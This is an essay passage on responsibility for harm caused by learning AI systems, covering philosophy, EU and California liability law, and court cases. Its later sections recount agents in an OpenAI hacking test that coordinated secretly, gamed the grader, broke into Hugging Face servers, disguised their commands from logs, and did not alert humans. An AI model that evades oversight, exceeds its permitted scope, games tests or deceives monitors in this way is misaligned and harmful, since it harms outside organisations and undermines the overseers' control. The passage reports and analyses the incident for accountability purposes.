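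Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* described a different obstacle in 1996, when most software was still written entirely by hand. Many people contribute to a computer system, so each can blame someone else, which Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. One of the paper's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included programming errors, the removal of hardware safeguards, poor testing and slow reactions to the first reports. Nissenbaum also warned that "the computer did it" is a tempting excuse, because a machine stands between the person and the harm. Two further barriers were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable and licences under which companies keep ownership of software but refuse liability for it.

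Nissenbaum argues that responsible people usually exist but institutions make them hard to find, whereas Matthias argues that there may be none to find. A firm that has lost its record of who approved the payment routine has the problem Nissenbaum describes, and would be wrong to claim that nobody was responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* connects the two views by pointing out that people expect an explanation after a failure, and that the more complex the system, the harder it is to give one.

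### Replies to Matthias

The most direct reply is to blame the manager for an earlier decision. The manager didn't control the payment at 10:42, but did control whether the machine could pay new accounts. Similarly, if someone takes a sedative and then crashes their car, we blame them for deciding to drive, even though they couldn't control the car at the moment of the crash. On this view, the machine's unpredictability counts against the firm, because everyone knew about it beforehand and it was a reason to set tighter limits.

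This seems right for most accidents that will happen in the next few years, since many firms will skip obvious precautions. It applies less well when the firm did everything a careful operator would do and money still went missing. Defenders of the reply can say that such a harm is an accident, like a lightning strike, and that the remaining question is who pays. They accept that nobody is to blame and deny that this is strange. A harder case is a small lapse with an enormous result. Forgetting a phone call during a lesson is still a minor fault if the machine then repeats it 400 times.

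A second group of replies attaches responsibility to a role. A ship's captain answers for a grounding that happened while the captain was asleep, and a minister may resign over a subordinate's mistake. Even if they did nothing wrong, they owe an explanation, an apology and repair because they accepted the position. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of sufficiently high rank should accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. The firm could likewise make one person responsible for the lessons, one for the gate's permissions and one for approving new weights.

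The role may go to whoever is easiest to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a collision, for the person nearest a machine who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An employee who approves 200 payment requests a day could easily end up in this position. A role should therefore carry responsibility only if it comes with at least the authority to switch the machine off and a budget for testing it.

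Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is four separate gaps. A culpability gap exists if nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists if the people involved can't explain, to themselves or others, why the thing happened. A public accountability gap exists if the person who can't explain is a public official, because citizens then lose their means of checking how officials use their power. An active responsibility gap exists if the people who should prevent the next harm don't know this is their job or can't do it.

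Distinguishing the gaps is useful because they need different remedies. In the €8,000 case, the firm could close the active gap by giving an employee the duty to run weekly drift tests, but that employee might still be unable to explain a particular payment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to closing only the culpability gap, for instance by requiring the maker to pay for everything, because payment alone doesn't help anyone understand what happened.

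Others doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that we hold people responsible in several ways. We trace conduct to a person's character, ask for reasons, or impose consequences, and one of these can make sense where another does not. Parents, for example, correct a toddler whom nobody would call culpable. Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to accommodate machines too, partly by correcting the machine itself. Peter Königs (2022) is more cautious and asks those who see a gap to say exactly when one arises and why it would be so bad. If a technology causes less harm than what it replaces, it is unclear why a few harms without a culprit should count heavily against it.

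Königs's second challenge seems hardest to answer for an invoice error, because a firm that gets its money back and fixes the fault has lost little by having nobody to blame. It is easier to answer for a rejected job application, because the applicant wants to know whether the decision was fair, and compensation is a poor substitute for an explanation.

Most of these replies don't depend on explicit code. Blaming the manager for deploying the machine requires evidence about known risks and available precautions, which tests and memos can supply. Role duties require a written appointment. Königs's challenges and Tigard's point about imposing consequences would hold even if no one could read the weights. The parts about explanation do depend on code. With a conventional payment program, a programmer can close the accountability gaps by pointing to the line that skipped the check. For a learned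 computer, altered replay can show what made the difference, and decoders might one day show how, but engineers can't yet explain the reasons for a payment as confidently as that programmer could. Of Nissenbaum's remedies, clear standards of care and strict liability transfer easily to learned computers, but her call for simple, modular design has no obvious counterpart in a single latent state.

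### Product liability for software that learns

Courts often compensate people without finding anyone at fault. Under product liability, an injured person only has to prove that a product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this regime to software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

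National parliaments have to write the rules into their own law by the same date. As of June 2026, ten member states had published drafts and only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to the law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though the government said it would meet the deadline.

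The Directive wouldn't cover the €8,000. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination by itself, so an applicant whom the machine ranked unfairly couldn't use it either. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill some of these gaps but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, which leaves such cases to national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The firm would normally still owe the real supplier €8,000 and would have to rely on its contract with the maker for any refund.

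Suppose a clinic uses the same kind of machine to order medicines. Hurried staff skip the allergy check in several demonstrations, the machine learns to skip it too, and a patient has a severe reaction. The reaction is a personal injury, so the patient can claim compensation.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects that safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is close to the reverse of Matthias's argument, in which unpredictability excuses the maker.

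Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product was sold. As Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains, the Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates keeps that control. The Directive's preamble expressly includes machine-learning algorithms.

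The clinic's liability is less certain. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Staff who teach a machine to order medicines may have changed its purpose and its risks. But if the maker sold the machine as something to be taught, the maker arguably authorised the change and so kept it within its control. No court has decided such a case. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either and leave the two to divide it between them, which largely solves the problem of many hands for the patient.

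A substantial modification also restarts the liability period, which normally ends ten years after a product goes on the market. According to the preamble, continuous learning can amount to such a modification, and the product then counts as new from the moment of the change. A learned computer sold in November 2026 could therefore start under the old rules and come under the new ones after learning changes it substantially. Someone would have to date the change, which is another use for regular drift tests.

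#### Evidence and presumptions

A patient has no access to $h_t$ and couldn't read it anyway. Once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Under the preamble, this evidence can include documents that the maker has to create by compiling or classifying what it holds. The court can also ask for them in an easily understandable form, which a snapshot of a billion numbers surely isn't. It is an open question whether the court could order the maker to run a replay with the hurried demonstrations removed, because a replay generates new evidence instead of arranging what already exists.

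Presumptions help the patient even more. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* lists the grounds on which a court must presume a defect, including a defendant's failure to disclose evidence, a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, and an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. A product without the logging equipment the AI Act requires falls under the second ground, so a maker that left it out to save money could lose the case as a result.

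If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely for it to be presumed. The preamble gives machine learning as an example and says that the claimant needn't explain how the AI works, or even why it is hard to explain. The maker can rebut the presumption, but may struggle to with a learned computer, because the opacity that made the case hard to prove also makes it hard to disprove. Opacity usually protects whoever holds the system, but here it can leave the maker liable.

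A manufacturer can still escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. If the defect is that the machine skips allergy checks, a few hundred test orders would have revealed it, even though the maker might correctly argue that no existing method can find a dangerous routine in a latent state. The defence looks stronger for a fault that appears only after a rare sequence of inputs that no tester would have tried. Member states can exclude the defence for particular types of product.

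Britain may follow. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI as products under strict liability. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and its final report is due in late 2027.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

California took a narrower step with Assembly Bill 316, enacted on 13 October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

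Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline refused him the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Rules Committee's report *AB 316* (2025) cites the case, and the state legislature's analysts knew of no defendant who had won with this argument.

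The law therefore rules out the defence that the machine acted by itself, which courts had already rejected, but it doesn't make anybody liable. If the firm operated in California and a supplier sued it over a missed payment, the supplier would still have to prove a breach of contract or of a duty of care. The firm could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that the machine's maker deserves a larger share of the blame. Business groups had feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved, and senators amended it in September 2025 to protect these defences. Altered replay would be permitted evidence, and the firm could have a good defence if it showed that the machine missed the payment only because of the maker's April update.

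Two American decisions from 2025 show how courts handle such cases without entering the philosophical dispute. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product-liability claims over her son's death to proceed against the maker of a chatbot, without deciding whether the company was liable. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash to a driver who had reached down for a dropped phone while using Tesla's Autopilot. It assigned the other 33% to Tesla, which it ordered to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The jurors judged what Tesla had built and how it had warned its customers, and didn't have to trace the crash to particular weights.

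### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents did serious harm that nobody had instructed them to do, and outsiders then tried to find out why. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could break into practice software. The test gives each agent one target and one specified weakness, and forbids any other route. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

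About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal system. Over the following days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up work and recruited volunteers. Much of this activity was aimed at cheating the test. From 11 July, about 700 agents helped break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and copied private material. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

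OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at the company, and METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote before each action. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

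#### Motive from written records

The agents had worked out the expected answers to the test within hours. From a paper about the test, they had inferred that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how this grader worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

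To estimate motives, the investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping peers. (An agent could have several motives.) The investigators didn't check these labels in detail, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general picture, which the messages also support.

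The agents' reasoning also gave evidence of what they thought was permitted. One noted that its instructions covered only the practice target. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. When one asked the others whether it could e-mail a researcher for access to data, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

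If a person wrote notes explaining a decision, prosecutors would treat them as proof of intent. A language model's notes are weaker evidence, since they may not reflect how it reached its decision, but several findings rely on them almost entirely.

#### Gaps in the evidence

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised its actions so that the log listed one command while the system ran another. All the cases METR found were small tests aimed at fooling a grader the agents imagined, and the preparations were visible elsewhere in the same transcripts. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR can't rule out that its searches missed subtler tampering.

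The transcripts were also too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents sometimes took on the viewpoint of the agent they were examining and described plainly deceptive conduct too favourably. METR caught some errors late and expects others remain.

More important for assigning responsibility, the investigators couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could read that an agent joined because its task was impossible and its peers were joining, but couldn't test whether it would still join if given a solvable task. Their remit also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in some situations, which may have contributed.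 Shortly before this investigation began, METR had called for broader investigations that would also examine whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs, but had conceded that these could take months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. The state wants court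 orders, the surrender of any profits from the misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the orders would require monitoring systems and secure test environments.

Neither claim depends on what the agents wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous. This is the legal form of the first reply to Matthias, that the company is responsible for setting the agents running.

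METR's chronology offers some support for that argument. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the internal system they later used for messages, where they were already leaving each other notes. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, replaced the system with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. The first messages of the new run appeared the next day. OpenAI has also said that agents had used such message boards in training since May. A court would want to know who approved the restart and what they knew. METR didn't assess the safeguards. The complaint also says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times, though these weren't 80 separate attacks on outsiders.

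OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". If AB 316 applies to a suit by the state, OpenAI couldn't use the lack of human direction as a defence. It isn't certain that the law applies, because it refers to harm to the plaintiff. OpenAI could still argue that nobody foresaw 1,200 isolated agents organising themselves. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That reply also weakens the argument that nobody foresaw the attack, since a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

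### The same investigation without written reasoning

If the agents had been learned computers of the kind Zhuge and colleagues hope for, with one latent state driving text, images and actions, the investigators would have had messages, action logs and perhaps snapshots, but no reasoning in words.

They could still have told much of the story. Messages between machines have to cross a boundary, where somebody can record them, so the number of participants, the order of events and the division of labour would have come out about the same. The shared interest in the grader would have too, because the agents discussed it openly. (If the machines had exchanged pieces of latent state instead of text, even this would have been unreadable.)

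The lost evidence would mostly concern what each agent took to be allowed. Actions alone don't show whether the 700 attackers overrode a rule or never understood it. This matters for repairs because clearer instructions might help agents that didn't understand the rule, but not agents that overrode it. The investigators would also have learned that no agent alerted a human, but not that hardly any had considered it. Disguised actions would have been harder to interpret, since the investigators could no longer compare an agent's log with its own account of what it was doing. Only a log kept entirely outside the agents' reach would have let them establish what had happened.

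Decoders might recover some of this. An investigator could train a probe for "this action is forbidden" on ordinary tasks where the rules are clear, then apply it to snapshots from the attack. But the probe might only detect that rules were mentioned, and nobody could check its output against the truth in the cases that mattered.

If the company also preserved the weights, snapshots would allow a test that METR didn't have. An investigator could take 100 agents from the hour before they joined the attack, replace each impossible task with a solvable one, and count how many still joined. In another set of runs, the investigator could keep the original tasks but remove the peers' messages. If the attack stopped in both sets, the impossible task and the peers, which one agent had written about, were jointly necessary causes, much like the e-mail and the lesson at the firm. The test would also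 be worth running on language-model agents, because it doesn't rely on what a model writes about itself.

Replaying the attack would be much harder than replaying one payment, because the agents read each other's messages. If one agent stayed out of the attack in the replay, hundreds of others would read something different next. The investigator could hold the messages fixed and learn about one agent at a time, or rerun the whole group and let the histories diverge. Rerunning the group would also mean restarting the agents that broke out of their last test environment, so it would need a stronger sandbox.

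California's case would lose less than METR's if the agents' reasoning could not be read. The evidence about the restart, the earlier warnings and the public assurances comes from OpenAI's staff and documents, not from that reasoning. The complaint, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), also alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This would be much harder to prove about a machine whose only record of its workings was an array of numbers.
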